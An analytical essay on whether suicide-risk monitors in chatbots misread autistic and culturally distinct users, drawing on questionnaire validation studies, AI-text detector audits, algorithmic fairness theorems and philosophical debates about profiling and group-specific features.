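Questionnaires can find suicide attempts that never reached a hospital, but only if people understand the questions the same way. Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2020) tested this for the SBQ-R, a widely used four-question survey, in *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults*. They compared the answers of 188 autistic adults and 183 adults from the general population, then interviewed 15 of the autistic adults as they filled in the survey.

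Eleven of the 15 participants struggled with a question about how likely they were to attempt suicide "someday". One noted that this could mean next week or in thirty years. Another saw no difference between the answers "never" and "no chance at all". For suicidal thoughts in the past year, the highest option was "5 or more times", which didn't seem like a lot to one participant. Some objected that the questionnaire had no option for serious suicidal thoughts without a plan.

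Autistic adults found the "someday" question the hardest to answer, yet their answers tracked overall suicidality more closely than other people's did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Cassidy and colleagues calculated a figure of 0.86 for autistic adults and 0.80 for the general population from the survey answers, a form of differential item functioning.

They had expected the opposite for a question about telling someone else of one's suicidal intent. If autistic people find this harder to communicate, their silence should be less reassuring. But the two figures were close (0.69 and 0.71), and the difference failed a stricter statistical test, so it is weak evidence for a rule that treats autistic users' silence as less reassuring.

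In a follow-up, *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire* (2021), Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire with the help of autistic adults. The new version, the SBQ-ASC, has clearer answer options and includes questions about how long suicidal thoughts last and why some people kept them to themselves. Respondents can use a picture, such as a thermometer, to judge how likely they are to act. The researchers gave it to 689 adults, including some who suspected they were autistic but had no diagnosis.

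| | Autistic | Possibly autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 308 | 113 | 268 |
| Had attempted suicide | 37% | 23% | 9% |
| Had told someone about being suicidal | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| *Reasons for not telling anyone* | | | |
| Worried about the consequences for themselves | 29% | 34% | 12% |
| Not sure how to express their thoughts | 29% | 30% | 10% |
| Worried about the effect on others | 40% | 39% | 42% |

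Some autistic people seem to stay silent because they can't find the words or fear what will happen next. A monitor can do little to help them find the words, and it may increase their fear if they know that an honest answer could bring the police.

Among participants in the table who had ever had suicidal thoughts, about 73% of the autistic adults had told someone, compared with 49% of the non-autistic adults. This doesn't support a generalization that autistic people keep such thoughts to themselves. The autistic adults had been through more severe crises, which may be why more of them had spoken up. The participants volunteered for an online survey, so the rates may not hold for autistic people in general.

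The survey also didn't support another plausible generalization, that unplanned suicide attempts are more common among autistic adults. The researchers had expected this because several autistic adults in the earlier interviews described attempting suicide on impulse. Among participants who had attempted suicide, 17% of the autistic adults and 13% of the non-autistic adults said they had no plan, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 23 non-autistic participants had attempted suicide, so the survey could have missed a real difference. Either way, a designer shouldn't treat the absence of a plan as reassuring for anyone.

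At the recommended cut-off, the new questionnaire correctly identified 82% of the autistic and possibly autistic participants who had attempted suicide and 81% of those who had not. Its questions cover past attempts, which makes these results less impressive. Cassidy and colleagues advise against using it to predict future attempts or to compare autistic people's scores with other people's. A developer therefore couldn't use it to label both groups on one scale.

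Not every questionnaire has this problem. The researchers cite evidence that total scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire are comparable between autistic and non-autistic adults.

### A message from a swimming pool

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best description of what autistic people type to chatbots. They collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, then removed those about other people's experiences. Users described using ChatGPT to start tasks, interpret confusing messages and calm down. One had typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and said it helped.

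A cautious crisis monitor might flag that message because it contains a plea for help and a word for acute distress. But it has no suicidal content, and a noisy, crowded pool is a likely enough explanation for the distress. The user probably needed advice on finding a quiet place. A monitor that ignored the message would usually be right, though it would miss the occasional person for whom being overwhelmed is the start of a suicidal crisis. A short, literal question such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" could separate the two cases.

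Frequent false alarms could harm people who use a chatbot to calm down. Under AB 1988, the California bill that would have suspended a chatbot after a second crisis expression, someone who wrote "overwhelmed" twice in a weekend could have lost access to their chatbot.

These posts also show the matter-of-fact style. One user liked that ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another brought it difficult emotions so as not to "overburden the people I love". A monitor might treat that last phrase as a sign of suicide risk, since an influential theory of suicide holds that people who feel they are a burden are more likely to want to die. In Cassidy's 2021 survey, feeling like a burden correlated with suicidality at 0.63 among the autistic and possibly autistic adults, compared with 0.23 for camouflaging. But the user may just have been considerate.

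Where the monitor runs also matters. Some users have ChatGPT make blunt drafts sound friendlier, and one called the result "the ultimate masking". The chatbot company's monitor can read the original draft, but a monitor on a school's or employer's email system would receive only the polished version, so it might do worse even if the two monitors were identical.

Ma and colleagues' study can't show how common any of this is, because people chose to post about their experiences and the researchers analysed themes without measuring how many users were in crisis. They describe the work as preliminary.

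A correct flag may also lead to the wrong kind of help. Most chatbots show users in crisis a helpline number, but many of the people Wilson and colleagues interviewed disliked phone calls, and one said they never call anybody except in an absolute emergency. An option to write instead would suit them better. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which isn't specific to autistic people, describes a user who avoided a crisis line because it had checked their location. Reid and colleagues mention a review of 28 studies on how autistic people use mental health services, none of which discussed helplines. So there is very little evidence on whether showing a helpline number helps autistic users.

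### What researchers have tested instead

Research on AI and autism has mostly dealt with software other than risk monitors. In 2019, *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* predicted that programs which read emotions from faces might misinterpret autistic people. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) summarizes later work with similar concerns, for example that voice analysis may label autistic speech "monotonous" and that hiring software may mistake a lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. These warnings are plausible, but they don't provide error rates for crisis monitors.

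The most detailed numbers are for detectors of AI-written text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, investigated reports that these detectors often mislabel autistic people's writing. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Some posts came from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories.

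| | Autism forums | General forums |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI-written, all posts | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Flagged when every post was cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The second test was necessary because posts in the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. After adjustment for length and other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 1.5 times as high for posts from the autism forums, or about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

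Chambers and Kelley inferred autism from where people posted. They removed many posts by relatives of autistic people and kept anyone who had posted in the autism forums out of the general group. Some people will still have ended up in the wrong group, which would tend to make a real difference look smaller. But the two sets of forums also discuss different subjects, which could have created a difference unrelated to autistic writing. The researchers also couldn't confirm that people had written every post themselves.

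The most important limitation is that this detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, while a crisis monitor estimates whether the writer is in danger. The study shows that a text classifier can make more errors on posts from autism forums even if nobody designed it to. It gives no reason to expect a crisis monitor to flag autistic users too often rather than too rarely. The study also did not identify what in the posts led to the errors. Predictable text often looks AI-written, but the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly harder to predict.

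Tests of crisis classifiers are often too small to reveal a gap between neurodivergent and other users. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) validated one on 40 Reddit posts, 30 of which showed a crisis. The classifier recognized all ten harmless posts but labelled about three of the crisis posts harmless, which contradicts the study's description of a slight tendency towards false alarms. Forty posts are too few to estimate even the overall error rate with confidence, let alone compare error rates by neurotype.

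A proper audit would need millions of users. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are autistic and that 0.45% of them are at risk, three times the rate assumed for users in general. A million users would then include 20,000 autistic people, of whom 90 would be at risk. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity requires 250 at-risk autistic users, so an auditor would need about 2.8 million users and would have to know which of them are autistic.

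Even less is known about other neurodivergent users. *Protocol for socioecological study of autism, suicide risk, and mental health care* (Marlow, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) lists ADHD among the conditions associated with more suicidal behaviour in autistic people. This association doesn't show how people with ADHD write when they are in danger, and an auditor shouldn't assume that results for autistic users apply to them.

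### Would an "autistic expression" feature help?

The strongest case for having a monitor take a user's autism into account concerns tone. Suppose, using invented figures, that non-autistic people sound calm in 20% of their messages when they are in danger and 60% when they are not, while autistic people sound calm in 60% either way. For a non-autistic writer, a calm tone then cuts the odds of danger to a third. If the rest of a message suggests a 10% risk, a monitor that treats all writers as non-autistic will lower its estimate to about 4% when the tone is calm. That is correct for a non-autistic writer, but the estimate for an autistic writer should stay at 10%.

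In this example, the right feature would make the monitor ignore an autistic user's tone, because autistic people are equally likely to write in a flat tone whether or not they are safe. Ignoring tone for everyone would also protect autistic users, but it would cause more false alarms among other users, whose tone is informative. Comparing each message with the user's usual style might avoid this trade-off.

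Autistic people vary so much that it is hard to generalize much further. Chambers and Kelley note that researchers have described autistic language as repetitive and clichéd, but also as idiosyncratic and full of invented words. Most of the studies also left out people with intellectual disabilities, although Baker and colleagues found that recorded suicide attempts were more common among autistic people with these disabilities (about 2.4%) than among those without them (1.6%). A rule based on the people in Cassidy's surveys, who were mostly women diagnosed as adults, may not suit a teenage boy who barely writes.

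A feature that depends on a stated diagnosis would also miss many people who need it. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women were still undiagnosed at 18. In Cassidy's 2021 survey, adults who only suspected they were autistic were more than twice as likely to have attempted suicide as non-autistic adults. Inferring autism from users' writing instead would expose them to new risks. Chambers and Kelley describe researchers who built a classifier to identify autistic people from their tweets, then deleted the models and data because of the potential for harm and the lack of consent.

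Asking users is more respectful, and some already volunteer the information. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites research in which neurodivergent people told chatbots their neurotype because the default replies didn't suit them. They might stop if disclosing it also changed how a monitor scored them. Disclosure has gone badly for some people in other settings. One of Wilson's participants recalled a doctor saying "you don't look autistic" within three minutes of meeting them.

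Autistic people may also belong to other groups designers worry about. In Baker's data, 2.9% of autistic females had a recorded suicide attempt, compared with 1.2% of autistic males, and the rate varied severalfold between racial and ethnic groups. Some of that variation may come from how hospitals record attempts. About 93% of the autistic adults in Cassidy's 2021 survey were White, so the survey can't show whether autistic people from other backgrounds describe suicidal thoughts in the same way. AI-text detectors make more errors on people writing in a second language, according to research that Chambers and Kelley cite. If a crisis monitor misreads an autistic woman who writes in her second language, a rule about autism may correct only part of the error, and a separate rule about her language could push the score the other way.

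## The argument that equal protection requires group-specific features

When a monitor misses more people in one group than in another, its designers can leave the gap alone or try to close it. One argument holds that they must close it by telling the monitor how the group expresses distress. It has four premises:

1. People at equal risk have an equal claim to be noticed.
2. A monitor fitted to the majority notices people in some groups less often.
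3. Knowledge of how those groups express distress would narrow the gap at an acceptable cost.
4. Nothing else would narrow it as well.

Computer scientists and legal scholars have written a great deal about what an equal claim means, mostly with examples from bail, loans and diabetes screening. Judging whether group-specific features work, and work better than the alternatives, requires evidence about monitors.

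### An example that favours the argument

Suppose that groups A and B each have 10,000 users, 100 of them at risk. The monitor has a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, but it finds 80 of the at-risk people in group A and only 40 in group B. The designer then adds a feature that gives extra weight to bodily complaints. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
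| At-risk people found without the feature | 80 | 40 |
| At-risk people found with it | 85 | 70 |
| False alarms without the feature | 495 | 495 |
| False alarms with it | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Extra false alarms per extra person found | 139 | 23 |

In group B, sensitivity rises from 40% to 70% and the false positive rate from 5% to 12%. The monitor finds 30 more people and raises 693 more false alarms, or about 23 for each additional person found. In group A, the false positive rate rises just as much, but sensitivity rises only from 80% to 85%, because the monitor already finds most at-risk people there from what they write about their mood.

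The argument for using the feature in group B alone holds if finding one more person is worth more than 23 false alarms but less than 139. If a flag only brings up a helpline number, the operator might accept even 139, and could then use the feature for everyone without knowing anyone's group. If a flag leads to a police visit, even 23 may be too many. A group-specific feature therefore makes most sense when the response to a flag is moderately burdensome, such as having a reviewer read the conversation.

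### What people at equal risk can claim

The equal claim could mean that at-risk people in every group should have the same chance of being flagged, so that sensitivity is equal. But a monitor can't see who is at risk. It has only an estimate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is often better to treat people with the same estimated risk alike, using the most accurate estimates available. If finding an at-risk person has a benefit *b* and a false alarm has a cost *c*, their approach recommends flagging someone with estimated risk *r* when

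*r* ≥ *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, so is the threshold.

Equal sensitivity can conflict with this rule, as *Designing Equitable Algorithms* shows with a diabetes model that includes race. Patients benefit from a blood test if their risk is above 1.5%. With that threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. To miss 0.7% of patients with diabetes in each group, they would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then go without a worthwhile test, and a White patient with a 1% risk would have an unnecessary one.

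A defender of group-specific features can accept all this. If finding one person at risk is worth 50 false alarms, the formula gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. Among the people whom the bodily-complaint feature newly flags, 4.1% of those in group B and 0.7% of those in group A are at risk. If we treat everyone newly flagged within a group as equally likely to be at risk, a single 2% threshold would flag them in group B but not in group A. The defender can therefore drop the claim that sensitivity should be equal and rely only on the weaker claim that the monitor should estimate everyone's risk as accurately as it can.

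### Why all the errors cannot be equal

Equal error rates across groups may also be impossible. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

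Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are not just compatible but linked. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and positive predictive value *v*, the false positive rate is

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. When base rates differ like this and the predictive value is the same for both groups, the false positive rate and sensitivity can't both be the same. This also applies to a monitor. Before the designer adds the feature, about 14% of the people flagged in group A are at risk, and the group's false positive rate is 5%. A group with twice the risk and the same sensitivity and predictive value would have a false positive rate of 10.1%.

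Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- At-risk people have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.
- People not at risk have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

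Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

The equation can hold for both groups only if the monitor predicts perfectly (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0) or the groups have the same prevalence, *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a monitor can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of these exceptions nearly holds.

Groups A and B have the same prevalence, so the theorem doesn't justify the gap between them. Recorded prevalence often differs between real groups. In Coley's data, suicide followed White patients' visits nearly five times as often as Black patients' visits. When prevalence differs, designers have to decide which inequality matters more.

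In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Hellman argues that equal predictive value is the wrong test of fairness because it concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness concerns how to treat people. Hellman instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, because a decision-maker who balances the two errors differently for two groups is applying different rules to them. An unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't prove it.

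By this measure, the feature overcorrects. Without it, the monitor raises about 25 false alarms for each person it misses in group A and about 8 in group B. Using the feature in group B alone would raise that group's figure to about 40, so the monitor would go from overlooking its members too often to flagging them too readily. How much that matters depends on what follows a high score, and Hellman agrees that extra false positives are less of a concern when the result is help rather than punishment.

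### Does a lower detection rate mean that the monitor misreads the group?

Counting flags would not reveal the problem in group B. Without the feature, the monitor flags similar numbers of people in both groups, 575 in group A and 535 in group B, but it finds half as many at-risk people in group B.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example about culture. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group the reverse is true. An employer who knows only the second group's habits looks for finance students in both groups. It may hire the same share of each group, but it hires the less talented students from the first. The employer errs by ignoring group membership, just as a monitor that looks for "hopeless" in everyone's messages may flag the wrong members of group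 B.

Their alternative is to treat similar people similarly. For a monitor that flags or doesn't flag, the rule is

|P(flag *x*) − P(flag *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. Suppose that experts put a member of group B who writes about a heavy chest at a distance of 0.1 from a member of group A who writes about hopelessness. Their chances of being flagged could then differ by at most 10 percentage points. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to this measure of distance, which can take someone's group into account.

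But someone has to supply the distances, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might publicly impose them or a civil rights organization might publicly propose them. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) requires only a small random sample of comparisons, but its guarantee is weaker, covering similar subpopulations instead of every pair of people. Experts would still have to agree on the distances in the sample, and in the Singapore test of indirect messages, practitioners from the same profession agreed on only about half of their labels.

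A critic can also argue that a gap in detection does not show that a model misinterprets how a group expresses distress. Reeves's first model ranked Black and White patients equally well but caught a much smaller share of suicides among Black patients than among White patients, because it had learned from recorded suicide rates to score White patients higher. Adding information about how Black patients express distress would not have removed that difference in scores.

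Corbett-Davies and Goel argue more generally that when risk is distributed differently in two groups, error rates will usually differ even if every estimate is accurate. Using the COMPAS data, they built a model that ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than White ones (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75) but had a much higher false positive rate for them. They could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but this lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

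This objection is a reason for auditors to check how well a model predicts within each group as well as its error rates. Some audits, such as Rai's, have also found weaker predictions for one group. Improving accuracy should also help with the problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel describe. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, the more accurate a classifier is for a group, the less the problem affects that group. So the second premise is true of some monitors and some groups, but the audits differ so much on which groups that a designer shouldn't assume it without testing.

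### Would knowing the group help?

The same phrase can predict risk well in one group and badly in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel use drug arrests to explain how a model can learn such a difference. If police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same drug dealing, an arrest is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's behaviour than of a White defendant's. A model that includes race, or a separate model for each race, can learn to give arrests less weight for Black defendants.

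This works only if the outcomes used for training are free of label bias. If labellers dismissed messages about a heavy chest, or officials undercounted a group's suicides, as Rahman's results suggest, the model will learn their mistakes. A designer could avoid the faulty labels by setting the weight by hand, but would then rely on clinical studies that measured something else, usually which symptoms patients report to a doctor.

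Better labels may not be enough. Rai's team trained on questionnaire scores, and their separate model for Black users still brought no improvement. A group-specific feature might work in private conversations, but nobody seems to have shown this.

Suppose the belief about group B in the invented example is false, and bodily complaints there have nothing to do with risk. The feature would still flag the same 693 extra people who are not at risk, but it would find only about 4 of the 60 people whom the monitor had missed, and those by chance. That is about 157 false alarms per person found, compared with 23 if the belief is true. An operator who would accept 50 false alarms per person found should use the feature only if the operator is at least 37% confident that the belief is true. That is a modest requirement, but one well-known belief of this kind did not hold in Parker's comparison, where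 chest heaviness was equally common in both groups.

The operator also has to know who belongs to group B. Suppose it guesses from names and language, and is right about 80% of each group. If the groups are the same size, the number of false alarms per person found rises only from 23 to 28. If group B is a tenth of all users, most of the people assigned to it will belong to group A, and the number rises to 55. These figures assume that the wrong guesses are random, but people who have adopted the majority's language may also express distress as the majority does, which would make the mistakes less harmful for them.

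### Separate tracks or separate thresholds

A feature that uses race might be unfair or illegal even if it is effective. Hellman argues that a model may use race to decide which other traits count, an approach she calls different "tracks". For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending among White defendants but not Black ones, the model could use housing only for White defendants. She rejects setting different score thresholds by race, such as labeling people of one race high risk at a score of six and those of another at eight.

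Another of her examples, from Joshua Kroll and colleagues, is closer to the interpretation of distress. A social network tries to detect fake profiles by looking for unusual names. This works reasonably well for people of European descent, who mostly choose from a limited stock of names. But many Native Americans value unique names, so the network will wrongly flag their real profiles. If the system had information about which tradition a name came from, it could interpret the name correctly. This adjustment corresponds to the *d* term in the additive model of a monitor's score, because that term changes the meaning of one feature for one group.

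Hellman's legal argument concerns the US Constitution, under which courts are very sceptical of government decisions that treat people differently by race. Courts have nevertheless allowed the census to ask about race and the police to search for suspects of a race that a witness described. Hellman concludes from these cases that using race counts as different treatment only if it affects people fairly directly and the decision rests on a generalization about the racial group itself. She argues that a track affects people only indirectly, and that its generalization is about what unstable housing predicts for people of a given race.

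*Race-Aware Algorithms* agrees that American law does not prohibit all awareness of race. But Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court had not ruled on the cases she relies on. The Court has since barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, which may make courts less open to her view. Her analysis would apply more directly to a public school's monitor than to a private chatbot company's, because the constitutional rules bind only the government. It also wouldn't settle whether a rule about autism is legal, since disability has special protection under US statutes but not under the Constitution.

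The moral line between tracks and thresholds is harder to defend, and *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (Purves and Davis, 2023) examines whether there is one. The two can produce identical decisions in a points system. If the threshold is 10, giving members of a group 5 extra points for mentioning a heavy chest has the same effect as lowering their threshold to 5 for messages that mention one.

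It matters more whether the change makes the risk estimate more accurate. The extra points correct an error if a heavy chest is a stronger sign of danger in group B, but otherwise they hold members of group B to a stricter standard, whatever the designer calls the method. A separate objection is that even an accurate feature may wrong people by judging them as members of a group or by stigmatizing them.

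### Is anything else as good?

The case for the fourth premise starts with a theorem from a 2023 expansion of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that if group membership adds information about risk that the other inputs lack, then, under mild conditions, no policy that ignores it can be the best one. In their diabetes example, the model used only age and body mass index, and its nominal risk threshold of 1.5% amounted to 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from.

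But the theorem doesn't establish how much is lost, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the loss is "not always as large as one might expect". A chatbot's monitor can read a whole conversation, far more information than two numbers about a patient. If a user who mentions a heavy chest also writes that they have stopped eating and given away their cat, knowing their culture may add almost nothing. The chatbot can also ask a question when it is unsure. The theorem compares policies that use a fixed set of information, so it doesn't show that learning someone's group is better than learning more about the person.

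Another alternative to group-specific features is more varied training data. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that calls for such data are odd, because if group membership added no information, a model trained on enough people from one group would work for everyone. Someone who wants more data from group B but no group variable can answer that the monitor may never have encountered some of the group's phrases. Once it learns what a phrase means, it can respond to that phrase no matter who writes it.

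In the example, using the feature for everyone would find 155 people instead of the 150 found by using it in group B alone, but it would add 693 false alarms. The best reply in defense of group-specific features is that a shared rule can help group B just as much but causes many more false alarms in group A. The strength of this reply depends on how many more, which designers don't know for any real phrase because nobody has measured how often people use the phrase when they are well.

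The evidence supports the last of the four premises least. There is some evidence of gaps between groups, and local knowledge could plausibly help close some of them. But none of the studies of monitors tested a feature based on a group's way of expressing distress against a follow-up question, a shared phrase list or a better general model. The nearest comparisons favour general tools. The depression inventory developed in Punjab did worse among Punjabis in London than a general questionnaire, and a suicide-risk model with no features designed for Apache patients ranked them well by risk.

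Without the fourth premise, the argument does not show that designers must use group-specific features. The equal claim to protection still gives them a reason to look for gaps and try to close them, and a group-specific feature is one remedy they could test.

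## The argument that group-specific features wrong the people they describe

Two students at the same university type "my chest is heavy and I cannot sleep" to the same chatbot. One has set the nationality in her profile to China, and the monitor flags only her because it gives extra points to bodily complaints from Chinese users. Those points may save her if she is in danger, but if she has bronchitis, she can fairly ask why her nationality raised her score. Some philosophers would say that she has a complaint even if the rule is accurate on average.

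A woman born in Toronto to parents from Changsha has talked about her moods in English all her life, but the monitor also applies a rule drawn from patients in her parents' city to her because of her surname. Another user was adopted from China as a baby and raised by a white family in Ohio. A monitor that reads his place of birth will apply the rule to him and one that guesses from his name won't, though neither has any information about how he talks. A third user tells nobody where he comes from because he fears the immigration authorities, but the monitor infers it from his spelling and a festival he mentioned. If the alert includes the reason for his extra points, it also reveals his origin to the reviewer.

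### Treating people as individuals

People who object to profiling often say "Don't judge me by my group!" *Differences That Make a Difference* imagines an ambitious young woman saying this to an employer who expects women to leave work to raise children. Applied to a monitor, the argument runs:

1. Everyone has a claim to be treated as an individual.
2. A monitor that gives a user's words more weight because of how other members of the group talk does not treat that user as an individual.
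3. The monitor therefore wrongs the user, even if it is right about the group.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer attacked this kind of reasoning in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all evidence about individuals depends on generalizations. The word "hopeless" raises a user's score only because other people who wrote it were often depressed. Read literally, the second premise would rule out every feature a monitor has, including the ones nobody minds. Schauer still thought some generalizations were less acceptable than others. In his view, people tend to give race more weight than the evidence warrants, which can be a reason to restrict even accurate generalizations about it.

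In 2011 the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more workable standard, that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available. By this standard the monitor may use the student's nationality, and leaving it out could even be a failure to treat her as an individual. But the monitor must also use any better information it has.

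The woman from Toronto shows how much this can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that at-risk users who grew up in China mention a heavy chest eight times as often as their peers who are not at risk, while the ratio is only two for users of Chinese descent who grew up in Canada. If the two subgroups are the same size, and those not at risk mention it equally often in both, a single rule for everyone will use a ratio of five. Starting from a risk of 0.15%, it will estimate 0.75% for anyone in the group who uses the phrase. The correct figures are 1.2% for those who grew up in China and 0.3% for those who grew up in Canada. The monitor is well calibrated for the group as a whole, but it estimates her risk at two and a half times the correct figure. If she has mentioned her childhood in Toronto, the monitor could have used that to make a more accurate estimate.

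Lippert-Rasmussen's standard gives operators a reason to collect more personal information. To treat the adopted man fairly, a monitor would need information about his adoption. The standard also gives little protection to the man who hides his origin, unless "reasonably available" excludes what a monitor can infer against his wishes.

*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013) gives choice a larger role. It allows generalizing but requires respect for people as autonomous. The later article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* explains this as taking due account of what people's self-defining choices reveal about them. Eidelson adds that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them.

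On this view, the Toronto woman has a complaint if the monitor gives her surname more weight than years of messages in which she has chosen to describe her moods directly. The student with the Chinese passport has a weaker complaint if she has typed only one sentence, because the monitor has little other evidence. The man who hides his origin has also made a choice, but it mainly shows that he doesn't want others to use the information, so his best complaint is probably about privacy.

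The argument is also stronger against some group-specific features than others. A rule that adds points to every message from Chinese users (the *c* term) rates even a question about pharmacy hours as more alarming. A rule about chests (the *d* term) at least depends on what the user wrote.

### Wronging people by what one believes about them

Someone could grant all this and still object to the inference itself:

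1. Believing something demeaning about people because of their group can wrong them, even if the evidence supports the belief.
2. A monitor that relies on group statistics forms such beliefs, or leads its reviewers to form them.
3. The monitor therefore wrongs users, whatever happens after the flag.

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, defends the first premise with the example of someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that he is a bad tipper. Basu thinks this belief wrongs the diner even if it is true and supported by statistics. Racist institutions have shaped the world that the statistics describe, so evidence can support a racist belief. Brinkerhoff (2025), in *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*, considers a similar idea, that sexism may produce sexist beliefs through institutions as well as through people's feelings. An unprejudiced designer could form a false belief about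 a group from records that unequal care has distorted.

In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. Doxastic wronging is the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone, because what we believe about people is part of our relationship with them. Moral encroachment is the claim that morality affects whether a belief is justified. In a common version, one needs more evidence for a belief about someone when being wrong would be morally worse.

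Critics dispute the claims that morality changes the standards of evidence and that beliefs can wrong people. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner*, a 2020 interview on the podcast Journal Entries, the philosopher argues that racist beliefs are faulty because they don't fit the evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, and that morality need not change the standards of evidence. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* discusses a party where almost all the catering staff are non-white, and a guest assumes the only non-white guest is staff and asks them for a drink. The paper argues that beliefs don't wrong people, and that we are misled when the inference itself seems to be what offends.

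Gardiner's reply applies to many of the beliefs a monitor might encourage. A reviewer who concludes from a common idiom that a user is suicidal has made a statistical mistake, because the idiom makes that only slightly more likely. The models in Goel's experiment made a similar mistake when they attributed immigrants' distress to their immigration status, which the posts didn't mention.

The remaining case is a reviewer who believes exactly what the numbers support. The objection is weaker here than in the case of the tipper, because thinking that someone may be suffering is not normally an insult, though it can feel like one to a person whose family treats mental illness as shameful. A reviewer who thinks "Chinese users hide their feelings" is closer to Basu's case, because that belief is about character.

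A designer can take the moral harm of false alarms into account without settling the dispute. The formula for the threshold, *c* / (*b* + *c*), requires a higher estimated risk when a false alarm is more harmful. Someone who accepts moral encroachment would say that the monitor then needs more evidence before anyone may believe that the user is in danger, while Gardiner could say that it needs more evidence before anyone acts. On both views, the operator flags fewer people when false alarms are more harmful.

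### What a classification does to the group

Using a group-specific feature may change the people it describes, even if the feature is accurate and wrongs nobody when the designer introduces it. The premise is that people respond to how others classify them. According to the argument, the feature spreads or acts on a claim about a group, and people's response makes the claim more rigid or keeps it in use after it stops being true. Members of the group then have to live with an image of themselves that they did not choose.

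The philosopher Ian Hacking called the first step a looping effect. Classifying people changes them, and the changes then alter what the classification describes. His best-known example is multiple personality, which was rare in 1970. More patients came forward as therapists and television publicized it. The first patients typically had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17.

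People sometimes change how they express distress to fit what others are looking for. Liberians, for example, learned to tell aid workers stories that fitted a diagnosis of trauma. Monitors could have the opposite effect and lead people to avoid the phrases that they detect. Suppose that 10% of at-risk users in a group write a certain phrase, and 1% of the others do. If the group learns that the phrase brings the police, and half of the at-risk users who write it stop while the others don't change, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 5. The monitor will then give the phrase too many points until someone tests it again.

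A feature can also create evidence for itself. Parker's Chinese and Australian patients reported chest heaviness about equally often. If a monitor gave the complaint extra points only for Chinese users, nearly all the chest alerts in a reviewer's queue could come from Chinese users. The reviewer would conclude from these alerts that Chinese people express distress through the body, although the monitor had produced the pattern.

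Phrasing claims about groups as generics makes the problem worse. Generics are statements, such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", that don't specify how many members of the group they apply to. People accept this one although very few mosquitoes carry the virus, and the Princeton philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that they do so because the property is dangerous. A statement linking a nationality with suicide could gain acceptance in the same way. In a 2012 experiment, Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek read children and adults a picture book about an invented kind of people called Zarpies. Those who heard generic sentences, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", were more likely to think Zarpies shared an inborn nature than those who heard the same facts about individual Zarpies.

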